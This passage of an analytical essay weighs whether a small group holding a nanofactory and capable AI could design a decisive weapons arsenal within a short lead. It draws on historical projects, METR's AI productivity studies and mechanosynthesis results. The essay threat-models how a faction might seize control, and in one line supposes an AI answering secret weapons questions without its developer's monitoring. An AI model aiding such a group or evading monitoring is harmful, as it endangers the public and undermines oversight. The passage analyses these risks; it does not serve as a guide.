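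Rapid prototyping also starts only when the factory does, so it uses up the lead, while designing in advance does not. Prototyping could greatly help a small group improve a nearly finished weapon, but a state with thousands of engineers could make better use of it by pursuing many designs in parallel and studying the results of each.

Another shortcut is to copy an existing weapon in better materials. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described a rocket engine grown in a vat by assemblers, with over 90% less mass than a metal engine. He called it "fundamentally quite conventional" because its main novelty was replacing dense metal with light, carefully arranged structures. Copying would let a group start from a design that others had already debugged.

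The Soviet Union's copy of the American B-29 bomber suggests how much work might remain. Soviet engineers had complete aircraft to take apart, and their government gave the project very high priority, but they still took about two years, from mid-1945 to May 1947, to fly the copy. Much of that time went into learning to make the parts, which a nanofactory would do by itself. But some went into redesign, because Soviet factories rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses that did not match the American ones. A tenfold change in weight would cause more trouble than those small differences in thickness. A much lighter engine would alter an aircraft's balance and vibrations, and would probably require changes to its control software.

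Copying might therefore save most of the design work on a simple weapon, but less on a complicated one. A small group could copy weapons, though a state or an arms company would have the original drawings and test records. The copy would be an improved weapon of a kind that rivals already know how to fight. Against a strong opponent, the group would probably have to rely on having many weapons.

Published designs would help too. Yudkowsky imagined a later world in which people trade designs as they now trade software, and no single country does more than a fraction of all the engineering. A small group could then buy or download tested motors, batteries and sensors, and concentrate on combining them. This might cut the design work from thousands of person-years to dozens. But rivals could download the same files, and a large library of designs would exist only once nanofactories were common,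 so the group with the first nanofactory would have few designs to download when it most needed them.

Stealing designs is more promising, because one insider could steal 10,000 person-years of work by copying a file that tells a nanofactory exactly how to build a weapon. But the original owner would still have the design and would know its weaknesses better than the thieves. The thieves would gain a lead only if they had a working nanofactory and the owner did not.

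Without advanced AI, the most plausible way for fifty people to get an arsenal within sixty days is probably to use designs that already exist. A defence ministry would need to have designed the arsenal ahead of time, using the work of thousands of people, and a faction in the leading factory project would need to obtain the files. The files would also have to suit the faction's factory, and the designs would have to work without the ministry's engineers there to fix them.

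### What earlier weapons projects needed

In the Manhattan Project, most of the money and labour went into making the bomb material. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, attributes about 84% of that cost to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the material, and about 4% to Los Alamos, which designed and built the bombs.

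From 1964 to 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a country with few resources could design a nuclear weapon from public information, after other countries had already built them. The laboratory hired physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work. Two worked at a time, with one replacement. After about three person-years of work, they produced a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

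The table compares this result with the other examples, assuming that fifty people divide the work perfectly and have forty days once the factory is running.

| Design job | Person-years | Time for 50 people | Share they must finish early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | about 3 | 22 days | none |
| P-80 prototype | about 10 | 73 days | 45% |
| Los Alamos | about 2,700 | 54 years | 99.8% |
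| Hypothetical arsenal | 10,000 | 200 years | 99.95% |

The experiment is the best evidence that a few people can design a formidable weapon, but the conditions were unusually helpful. The physicists knew that such a weapon was possible and had twenty years of published science to draw on. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test and experienced staff told them what the result would be. Nobody built the weapon, so they never had to deal with faults in a real one.

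The two young physicists were also repeating what several countries had already done. If they could design a weapon from public information, so could a rival government. A small group that wanted a weapon its rivals could not counter would need to find something new, which would be more like the work at Los Alamos. There may be exceptions, since a simple idea can occur to only one group, but a plan that depends on having such an idea is weak.

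Published information may leave out a great deal of what weapons designers know, because some of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and do not write down. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapons designers and found that the designers relied heavily on judgement, which new designers learned by working with experienced ones. They argued that if a whole generation stopped designing nuclear weapons, later designers would have to reinvent part of the skill, even if they had the documents.

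They also pointed to the experience of other countries. The Soviet Union needed four years from August 1945 to test a bomb, even though its spies had obtained detailed information about an American one. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain still needed almost six years from its decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, to its first test. These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries also had to build the plants that made the material for their bombs. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that designing the bomb on paper did not cause the delays.

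A nanofactory would make some tacit knowledge unnecessary, such as a machinist's skill in shaping a difficult metal, because it would follow its instructions the same way every time. But a designer's sense of which simulation to distrust would matter as much as before, and perhaps more, since a group in a hurry would rely on simulations for almost everything.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was a small, secretive group that tried to develop weapons by itself. Richard Danzig and colleagues studied its programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for the Center for a New American Security, partly by interviewing members in prison. The cult had about 10,000 followers in Japan, some with scientific training, and estimates of its wealth range from several hundred million dollars to a billion. It worked on biological weapons on and off from 1990, but none of its attempts is known to have killed anyone.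 Its chemical programme began later and led to attacks in 1994 and 1995 that killed about twenty people and injured thousands. Police raided the cult's sites two days after the second attack.

Danzig and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two programmes to tacit knowledge, which the cult's members found harder to acquire in biology. Secrecy made this worse because the leaders gave sensitive work only to committed members, so they could not simply hire the best specialists or ask outside experts what had gone wrong.

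A nanofactory would have solved some of these problems, because much of Aum's trouble came from making things and getting them to work outside the laboratory. The cult is therefore poor evidence about how long design takes on paper, but much better evidence about debugging. A group that has to hide its work has few people to notice its mistakes and can't easily test a weapon in the open. A faction with official cover would be less affected by these limits than a cult, but it would still have to hide its purpose from most of the engineers who could help.

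A small group could perhaps manage a basic nuclear weapon design but would have great difficulty getting the material. Nanofactory weapons would be made from ordinary feedstock, so the difficulty would lie in the design. Treder pointed out that nuclear programmes need research and industry on a scale that other countries can track. Fifty engineers designing weapons at their computers would be much harder to notice. But if Yudkowsky is right, fifty engineers can't do the work of ten thousand, and this has protected everyone else.

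## What AI adds to weapons design

AI might let fifty people do the work of ten thousand. A group with one capable AI system could run as many copies of it as its computers allow, and each copy might work faster than a human engineer. The system could also have expert knowledge of many fields, including some that a team of fifty people would lack.

### Copies, speed and sequence

Extra copies help only with work that people can split up. Nobody can design the mounting for an engine before somebody has chosen the engine, and nobody can correct a fault before a test has revealed it. Let W be the total work in person-years, s the share that must happen in sequence, N the number of workers, and v their speed relative to a human engineer. Then

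design time = sW ÷ v + (1 − s)W ÷ (N × v)

The first term covers the steps that must follow one another, and the second covers everything the workers can share out.

Suppose 0.1% of the 10,000 person-years in the earlier example must happen in sequence. That is ten person-years, or about 3,650 one-day steps that each need the result of the step before. At human speed, 100,000 AI workers would finish the rest of the work in about five weeks, but the chain of steps would still take ten years. Using a million workers instead would save only one month. If the 100,000 worked at ten times human speed, the whole job would take about a year.

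| Workers | Speed (human = 1) | Share in sequence | Design time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 1 | 0.1% | 210 years |
| 1,000 AI workers | 1 | 0.1% | 20 years |
| 100,000 AI workers | 1 | 0.1% | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 AI workers | 1 | 0.1% | 10 years |
| 100,000 AI workers | 10 | 0.1% | 1 year |
| 100,000 AI workers | 100 | 0.1% | 37 days |
| 100,000 AI workers | 1 | 0.001% | 73 days |

A sixty-day lead left forty days for design and testing. To finish in that time, 100,000 AI workers would need to run at about 92 times human speed.

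The 0.1% is an assumption and may be too high. Los Alamos did its roughly 2,700 person-years of work in 27 months, so its longest chain of steps took at most 27 months, or about 0.08% of the total. A larger project may not have a longer chain. If the arsenal's chain also took 27 months, 100,000 AI workers would need to be only about 21 times as fast as people. But some of the steps at Los Alamos were experiments, which faster thinking would not shorten.

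Running more copies of an AI, or running them faster, takes more computing power. A faction inside a leading AI company may already have access to a large data centre, whereas outsiders would have to rent or steal so much computing time that somebody would probably notice. An AI company's leaders could therefore run many copies much more easily than fifty people with a nanofactory could.

AI's breadth of knowledge also helps with finding conflicts between parts. One engineer would need about 250 years to check how the 1,000 kinds of part in the earlier example might interfere with each other, but 100,000 AI workers could in principle do it in five hours. They might also catch problems that fall between two specialisms, because the same system would understand both the airframe and the software that steers it. The check would be useful only if the system could tell a harmless interaction from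 a dangerous one.

A secretive group would gain the most from AI's breadth of knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo's secrecy kept it from asking outside experts what had gone wrong in its weapons program. An AI system could answer such questions without anyone else learning the secret, if it complied and its developer was not monitoring its use.

### From automated engineering to new strategic weapons

The idea of having machines design weapons is as old as the debate about assemblers. In 1986 Drexler expected automated design systems to create nanosystems too complex for human designers. The Foresight Institute writer pointed out that this did not require AI that was autonomous or as intelligent as a person. The writer also thought the prediction had come true so early that people now take it for granted, since nobody could design today's complex machines with pencil and paper.

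That seems right about microprocessors. But engineers have had these tools for decades, and the F-35 still cost more than $50 billion to develop. Engineers have mostly used better tools to attempt more complicated machines, and their teams have stayed large. A small group that wanted only a simple weapon could use the tools to reduce the work, but a group trying to beat a modern military would have to match the complexity of that military's weapons.

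By 2025 the claims had become much bolder. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' public statements into schools of thought. In what it calls the dominance doctrine, AI takes over the research that improves AI, and the leader's advantage grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI for military research until it can neutralise its opponents with few resources. Such AI might produce new weapons of mass destruction, much better missile defences and large swarms of drones, according to writing the paper cites by Leopold Aschenbrenner and by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute.

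Supporters of the rival replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large share of human work without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. Amadori and colleagues describe both doctrines without testing either. The dominance doctrine is also mainly about superpowers. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that won the race might not remain internally stable, so the weapons could end up serving a faction that did not build them.

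*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI specialised in a single field, such as robotics, could help design cheap and very destructive weapons well before anyone builds a general superintelligence. This argument applies more directly to small groups. A general system would be a route to every other strategic technology at once, because it would combine better judgement with speed, coordination and huge numbers of copies. The article's evidence for superhuman judgement comes from chess programs, which no human can now beat. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each one. A weapons designer has no such quick and reliable way to test a design.

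### Tools, assistants and AI that runs the project

How much AI helps depends on what it takes over from the engineer. A narrow design tool does one job that an engineer has set up, such as finding the lightest bracket that will carry a given load. An AI assistant can take on many tasks, but the engineer still decides what to do next and judges the results. An AI system that runs a project does both of these as well.

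With AI tools and assistants, the group's fifty people still make all the decisions. Each would have to become about 1,800 times as productive to do 10,000 person-years of work in forty days. The best evidence on how much assistants help comes from AI companies, whose engineers use them heavily.

Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before,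 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's researchers were mostly using AI as an assistant. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes people as still in control of the process, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. With the same gain in productivity, the fifty weapons designers would still need almost seventeen years.

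The real figure is probably much lower, since METR considered these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal polls that took staff little effort to answer. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Other surveys give smaller numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers and about fourfold in the documentation for one of Anthropic's models.

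Even an accurate figure for one person's work would not apply to a whole project. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, explored this in an analysis of Anthropic's coding figures. One reader calculated that if engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and the project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion, even instant coding can only double its output. In weapons design, the other half might include deciding what the weapon is for, settling arguments between teams and working out why a prototype failed.

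Outsiders can check very little of the Anthropic study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period.

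Doubling the pace of work at a company that builds AI is a large effect, but it falls far short of what fifty people would need to build the arsenal. AI assistants would be more useful to a defence ministry that assigned 5,000 engineers to the task. If AI made each engineer twice as productive, the ministry could finish in one year instead of two.

### Can AI run a project by itself?

The most widely cited measure of autonomous work is METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI systems. They defined a system's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. A system with a twelve-hour time horizon therefore succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a person twelve hours. The system itself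 may take much less time, or more.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on its earlier set of tasks. Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. She revised that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) after METR estimated a horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only weeks after her prediction. If the horizon doubled every four months from twelve hours, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about two and a half years.

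But the twelve-hour estimate is very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than a year of growth at that rate. METR had few very long tasks, and had guessed how long a person would take on many of them. The best systems could also complete nearly all the tasks, which made them hard to tell apart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of results, covers public models and skips some releases, so it can miss the stronger systems that companies keep for themselves.

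A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a long project. If ten tasks must all succeed and each has a 50% chance, the project has about one chance in a thousand of succeeding. A group that can recognise every failure can repeat each task until it works, which takes two attempts on average. So the length of task a system can handle matters less than whether a person or another system can tell good work from bad.

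METR's newest results suggest that AI does much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly, as software often can be by running it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Time horizons kept growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

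Designing a useful test for AI loosely resembles designing a weapon, since in both cases the designer must foresee how something complicated will behave and what could make the result misleading. The finding comes from one kind of task at one organisation, but it is consistent with a more detailed study of AI research from earlier in the year.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are AI systems that plan their own steps and use a computer to carry them out. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers by other researchers. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, further credit for experiments and full web access to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original researchers, who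 had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. When the researchers surveyed collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The research was poor, and the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after only five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests. Each used less than half of its credit for running models. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

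Kirgis and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for the main runs, and an OpenAI model failed in similar ways on the one question they gave it. They studied only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Newer models might do better, and the researchers plan to test some. Still, the difference between the engineering and the judgement is too large for a somewhat harsher or kinder grader to have removed it.

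A weapons project run by such agents might go wrong in much the same way. The agents could produce thousands of detailed drawings for a design they should have abandoned in the first week, or reject a promising design after one bad simulation. Fifty human engineers could supply some of the missing judgement, but they could not read the work of 100,000 AI workers, so they would have to trust other AI systems to choose what they reviewed.

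Copying a known weapon in better materials is easier than inventing a new one, because designers can measure the copy's weight, strength and range against the original. This is closer to the work that agents already do well. The agents in both studies did badly on open-ended problems, and finding a weapon that rivals cannot counter is one of these. AI may therefore help a small group produce more of the weapons that armed states already understand, and only some years later help it develop weapons that surprise them.

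In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that even the engineering is as far along as the charts imply. He compared forecasts and benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work. Real tasks were messier, and the tasks that AI could complete were much shorter. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a definite right answer because a machine can score them.

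His comparison is imperfect because staff choose which work to give an AI system. They may keep the tasks they expect it to fail, or hand over harder ones as it improves. But the weapons project would resemble daily work at OpenAI more than it would resemble a benchmark, so his evidence should carry substantial weight.

Debugging, which Yudkowsky considered the weak point in plans for nanotechnology, is still difficult for AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that in developers' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on a well-defined optimisation problem, but the same models solve few complex debugging problems. A group could therefore get a weapon optimised for low weight and high efficiency that didn't work, and be unable to find out why.

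### Improving the AI during the lead

None of this evidence establishes what AI could do in a few years. A group might also hope that its AI would improve itself during the lead, from a mediocre weapons designer into a brilliant one. That depends on whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to keep the improvement going.

Cunningham and colleagues set out the condition for this as a product of three quantities:

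return to research × research gain per capability point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. It has grown at a similar rate to research effort, so the return is about 1. The research gain is how much more productive AI research becomes when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The 6.5 comes from studies of how that index responds to more computing power. The economists assume that better algorithms have the same effect.

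To reach the threshold of 1, each point must raise research productivity by at least 15% (1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15). Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents appeared, which gives a product of about 0.6. At that level, AI speeds up its own development, but the acceleration would fade if developers stopped adding researchers and chips. The estimate could well be too high because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. It has also been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

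METR's study of Anthropic came two months later. METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some reason to think that the loop is getting stronger. The reviewers agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but they think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This threshold is about the pace of AI development, not weapons.

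The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts fully recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. He notes that the acceleration is clear only when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a more cautious summary from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though the pace could increase further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

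The current acceleration in AI progress changes little for a group with a sixty-day lead. At 1.9 times the old pace, its AI would improve as much in those sixty days as it previously would have in 114. That could be a useful upgrade, but it would be unlikely to turn an assistant into a system that can run a weapons programme. Unless AI progress speeds up enormously, the group needs to have such a system before it gets the factory.

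Even if AI greatly speeds up its own development, it might improve much more slowly at weapons design. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI needs only the narrow kind to speed up its own development. It could become extremely good at making AI programs more efficient, where a computer can score each attempt at once, while improving slowly at work that depends on scarce data or slow feedback, both of which are common in weapons design. A system might calculate the strength of an airframe very well and still be no better than people at predicting how an enemy will respond to the aircraft.

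They also expect bursts of rapid AI progress to end. If a process has two necessary parts and AI speeds up only one, the other soon takes up nearly all the time. Some parts can also improve only so far. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. On this view, a period of very rapid AI progress might not last long enough, or spread widely enough, to produce an arsenal.

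### Weapons that need no factory

Cyber operations are an exception to much of this, because a finished program needs no raw materials and can be copied in seconds. Production adds almost nothing to the time a group needs, and deployment may take minutes. A group with a good enough AI system would not need a nanofactory. The evidence on AI's programming ability also applies more directly to cyber operations than to missiles or aircraft.

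*AI and Cheap Weapons* says that cyber capability is limited almost entirely by expertise, and that cyber is one of the fields where AI is most likely to become superhuman first. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders would gain more when both have AI, but it expects attackers to have the advantage against old, poorly maintained systems that important services depend on. AI agents have already carried out several serious intrusions, though those incidents are more relevant to who controls the agents than to what a group could design with them.

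Cyberweapons seem much less likely to give a lasting advantage. An attack usually depends on specific flaws in one system, and once the defenders fix them, every copy of the program fails. Attackers can test their methods on widely used software, but cannot easily test them on a rival's private network. Many military systems also have backups, or people who can take over by hand. A small group might cause a great deal of damage with cyberweapons and still be far from Bostrom's "complete world domination".

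Speed could matter more in cyber operations than in any other case. If an attacker's AI system could find and use software flaws faster than defenders could repair them, the attacker might stay ahead for as long as that was true. Defenders would need an AI system of similar quality, but the companies that make the software could see its source code and send repairs to every user. The group would probably also need a lead in AI to keep its lead in cyber operations.

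### Known weapons and new ones

Developers' safety rules distinguish between helping someone make a known weapon and helping to invent a new one. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help that lets them create a known threat. The "Critical" level includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating one of its agents as "High", which it called a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 that May, when it could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards.

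In both cases, companies were judging their own products, and they did not find that the AI had enabled anyone to build a weapon. Both judgements also concerned known weapons. A small group could still do terrible harm with a weapon that governments have studied for decades, but rivals have had time to prepare for it, and owning one would hardly give the group control over them. To gain an advantage that rivals could not counter, the group would need the kind of help described in the higher threshold.

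*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that some dangerous weapons are limited mostly by technical knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons also require costly materials and large industrial plants. AI would therefore most help groups that lack knowledge, and the paper's clearest example is Aum Shinrikyo. Better advice would surely have helped the cult, but a system that only answers questions could not have given its members the practical skill they also lacked. A nanofactory could replace some of that skill, so AI and nanofactories together are more worrying than either alone.

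None of the studies of AI engineering and research measures the design of a new class of physical weapon. Most test work on software and AI, where an agent can try an idea and see the result within minutes or hours. Researchers could use Kirgis and colleagues' method for a harmless substitute test, giving an AI system the requirements for a new industrial machine that engineers had designed but not yet made public, and asking those engineers to judge the result. For a really new machine, though, even the engineers' judgement would be provisional until somebody had built the design and tried it.

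## From a design to a working machine

A finished design is a prediction about how a machine will behave. To test the prediction, somebody has to build the machine, run it, work out why it failed and build it again. The time this physical work takes is the testing term in the comparison between a group's lead and the time it needs.

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had hardly ever fired with a live warhead because torpedoes were so expensive. Submarine crews soon reported that it didn't sink ships. Tests in 1942 showed that it ran about three metres too deep. When crews corrected the depth, the magnetic trigger often went off too early, and when they disabled that trigger, the backup jammed on square hits. The Navy took about twenty-one months to find and fix all three faults because each had hidden the next. A few dozen live firings before the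 war would probably have revealed all three, while more careful analysis might have found one.

AI that thinks faster shortens only part of this process. Roughly,

testing time = rounds × (time to build + time to run + time to diagnose)

In the earlier example, a weapon that needed twenty rounds took 420 days even with one-day prototypes, and 300 of those days went on fault-finding and redesign. If an AI system did that work instantly, the total would fall to 120 days. That is still three times the forty days available, and a faster AI system would not reduce it further. To finish in forty days, the group would have to get the weapon working within six rounds.

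Better simulation could reduce the number of rounds of building and testing by catching faults before a machine is built. Experiments that check several suspected faults at once could also reduce it. Inexpensive copies would help too. If 300 copies run without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of copies will fail, and a group with a nanofactory could run all 300 on the same day. But a part that has to last thirty days takes thirty days to test, unless the engineers speed up the wear artificially and correctly understand how the part wears out.

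The factory has to go through the same process before any lead can begin, and it is at a very early stage.

### What chemists can build today

Nanofactories would depend on mechanosynthesis, which forms chemical bonds by mechanically positioning molecules. A tool presses a reactive fragment against a chosen spot until the fragment bonds there, then pulls away. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random, and chemists choose conditions that favor the reaction they want.

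The hard part is releasing the fragment, which may stay attached when the tool withdraws because the tool can hold it only by bonding to it. Smalley called this the "sticky fingers" problem. He also thought the fingers would be too fat, because a reaction involves too many atoms for a tool to control all of them in such a small space.

For a long time neither side had much evidence. In 2005 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told advocates of molecular nanotechnology that nobody had done a mechanosynthesis experiment, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. Theorists had simulated a tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In one set of simulations, a tool containing germanium deposited the pair in only one try out of five, and a silicon version never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium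 tool succeeded every time.

Moriarty, though a sceptic, agreed to try the experiment. His group started in 2008 and spent about ten months on diamond, but got only a few blurred images of the surface. None of the simulations had predicted that imaging would be the main obstacle. A microscope's tip changes shape easily. On silicon, researchers can restore it by pressing it gently into the surface, but diamond is so hard that they have to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. The group switched to silicon and got better results.

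The theorists' collaboration had hoped to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. In 2023 a computational physicist who reviewed this history judged that the research on diamond was more or less dead. He guessed that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the current rate of work, if anyone could build them at all.

Laboratory results from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, have since made part of that verdict out of date. The company's chemists first described molecules that could serve as tools in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). Its main advance was a new way to use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which makes images by measuring a tiny electric current between a surface and a sharp metal tip. Researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so they can't use it as a dependable chemical tool. *Inverted-Mode Scanning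 Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how the company reversed this setup. The moving part carries the flat piece of silicon to be built on. Tall molecules of known structure stand on the surface facing it, and each works both as the microscope's tip and as a tool that can add or remove atoms.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used this method to place carbon atoms two at a time, in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They prepared two reactive spots on the silicon, lined up a molecule carrying a carbon pair and switched off the voltage. They then moved the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step until something changed, and checked the result with a fresh molecule. Their largest pattern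 contained eighteen carbon atoms, and their longest chain had four.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, where it was much less reliable. It left its carbon behind about half the time, and otherwise often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. When aiming for a particular arrangement, they managed only about five operations in a row. They then redesigned the molecule to remove silicon, chiefly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon. The new version removed a silicon atom every time, and they used it to take out about ten in sequence. When one operation left a stray atom on the surface, they could go back and remove it.

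The success rate for removing single hydrogen atoms comes from *Mechanosynthesis*, an article written for people interested in cryonics. The other figures in the table come from the papers themselves.

| Operation | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% | *Mechanosynthesis* |
| Leave a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
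| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

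These are the company's own results, and other laboratories still need to repeat them. If they hold up, Smalley's two problems are matters of design, at least for this handful of reactions. *Mechanosynthesis* draws the same conclusion. Its readers have a special reason to hope this is right, since cryonics depends on some future technology for repairing frozen bodies, but the paper says plainly that nobody has built an assembler.

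Even though each step usually works, a long sequence of steps would probably contain a mistake. The four carbon-placing steps on prepared silicon make a pattern of eight atoms, and the chance of completing all four without a mistake is about 70%. At 93% per step, a hundred steps would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 2%. A larger product would therefore need a way to find and correct errors automatically.

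Scale is a much bigger problem. Ten kilograms of carbon contain about 5 × 10²⁶ atoms. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed devices that would each perform more than a million operations a second. If each device performed a million operations a second and placed two atoms each time, it would take about three million billion devices to build a ten-kilogram carbon product in a day. The researchers in Ottawa use one molecule at a time, pause to take pictures, and move to a new molecule after each transfer because the old one is spent. They have not yet made any part of a machine that could do this work for them.

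### How far off a factory might be

Forecasters had little evidence to use before these results. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review published for what became Open Philanthropy, found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought a form powerful enough to change society might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other experts the reviewers consulted expected it to take longer. Nobody has built the factory in the decade since, but this wasn't a fair test of Drexler and Phoenix's forecast because the agreement it assumed was never reached.

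The experts also disagreed about the route. Moriarty favoured building with microscopes, as the Ottawa company does. Drexler preferred to start with soft materials such as proteins and folded DNA, which assemble themselves in water, and use them to make stiffer and more precise machines. Living cells already follow genetic instructions to build proteins from small molecules, so the start of this route is plainly possible. Richard Jones, a physicist who also preferred soft materials, doubted that anyone could use soft machines to build hard ones.

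The most explicit forecast dates from 2022. Its author had a doctorate in a relevant field and had spent the equivalent of nine months' full-time work on the subject, but he described his figures as rough and unstable. He put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at all at somewhere between 20% and 70%. If it is possible, his median date was 2110. He gave it a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For a world where such AI comes first, he multiplied three guesses:

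16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (the technology is possible) × 40% (AI then leads to it by 2040) ≈ 3%

People who expect AI to advance faster can substitute their own figure. An 80% chance of transformative AI by 2040 would give a result of 16%. He also thought that if technical progress proved easier than it seemed, the most likely reason was perhaps surprisingly quick progress with scanning microscopes. The Ottawa results are progress of that kind and seem a good reason to raise the 50% somewhat, but a result involving eighteen atoms is very little evidence about when anyone will have a factory.

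If AI progress is fast, most of the remaining disagreement is about the 40%, that is, about whether AI could get from a few dozen atoms to a factory in a few years when people have needed decades to get this far.

### Whether simulation could replace experiments

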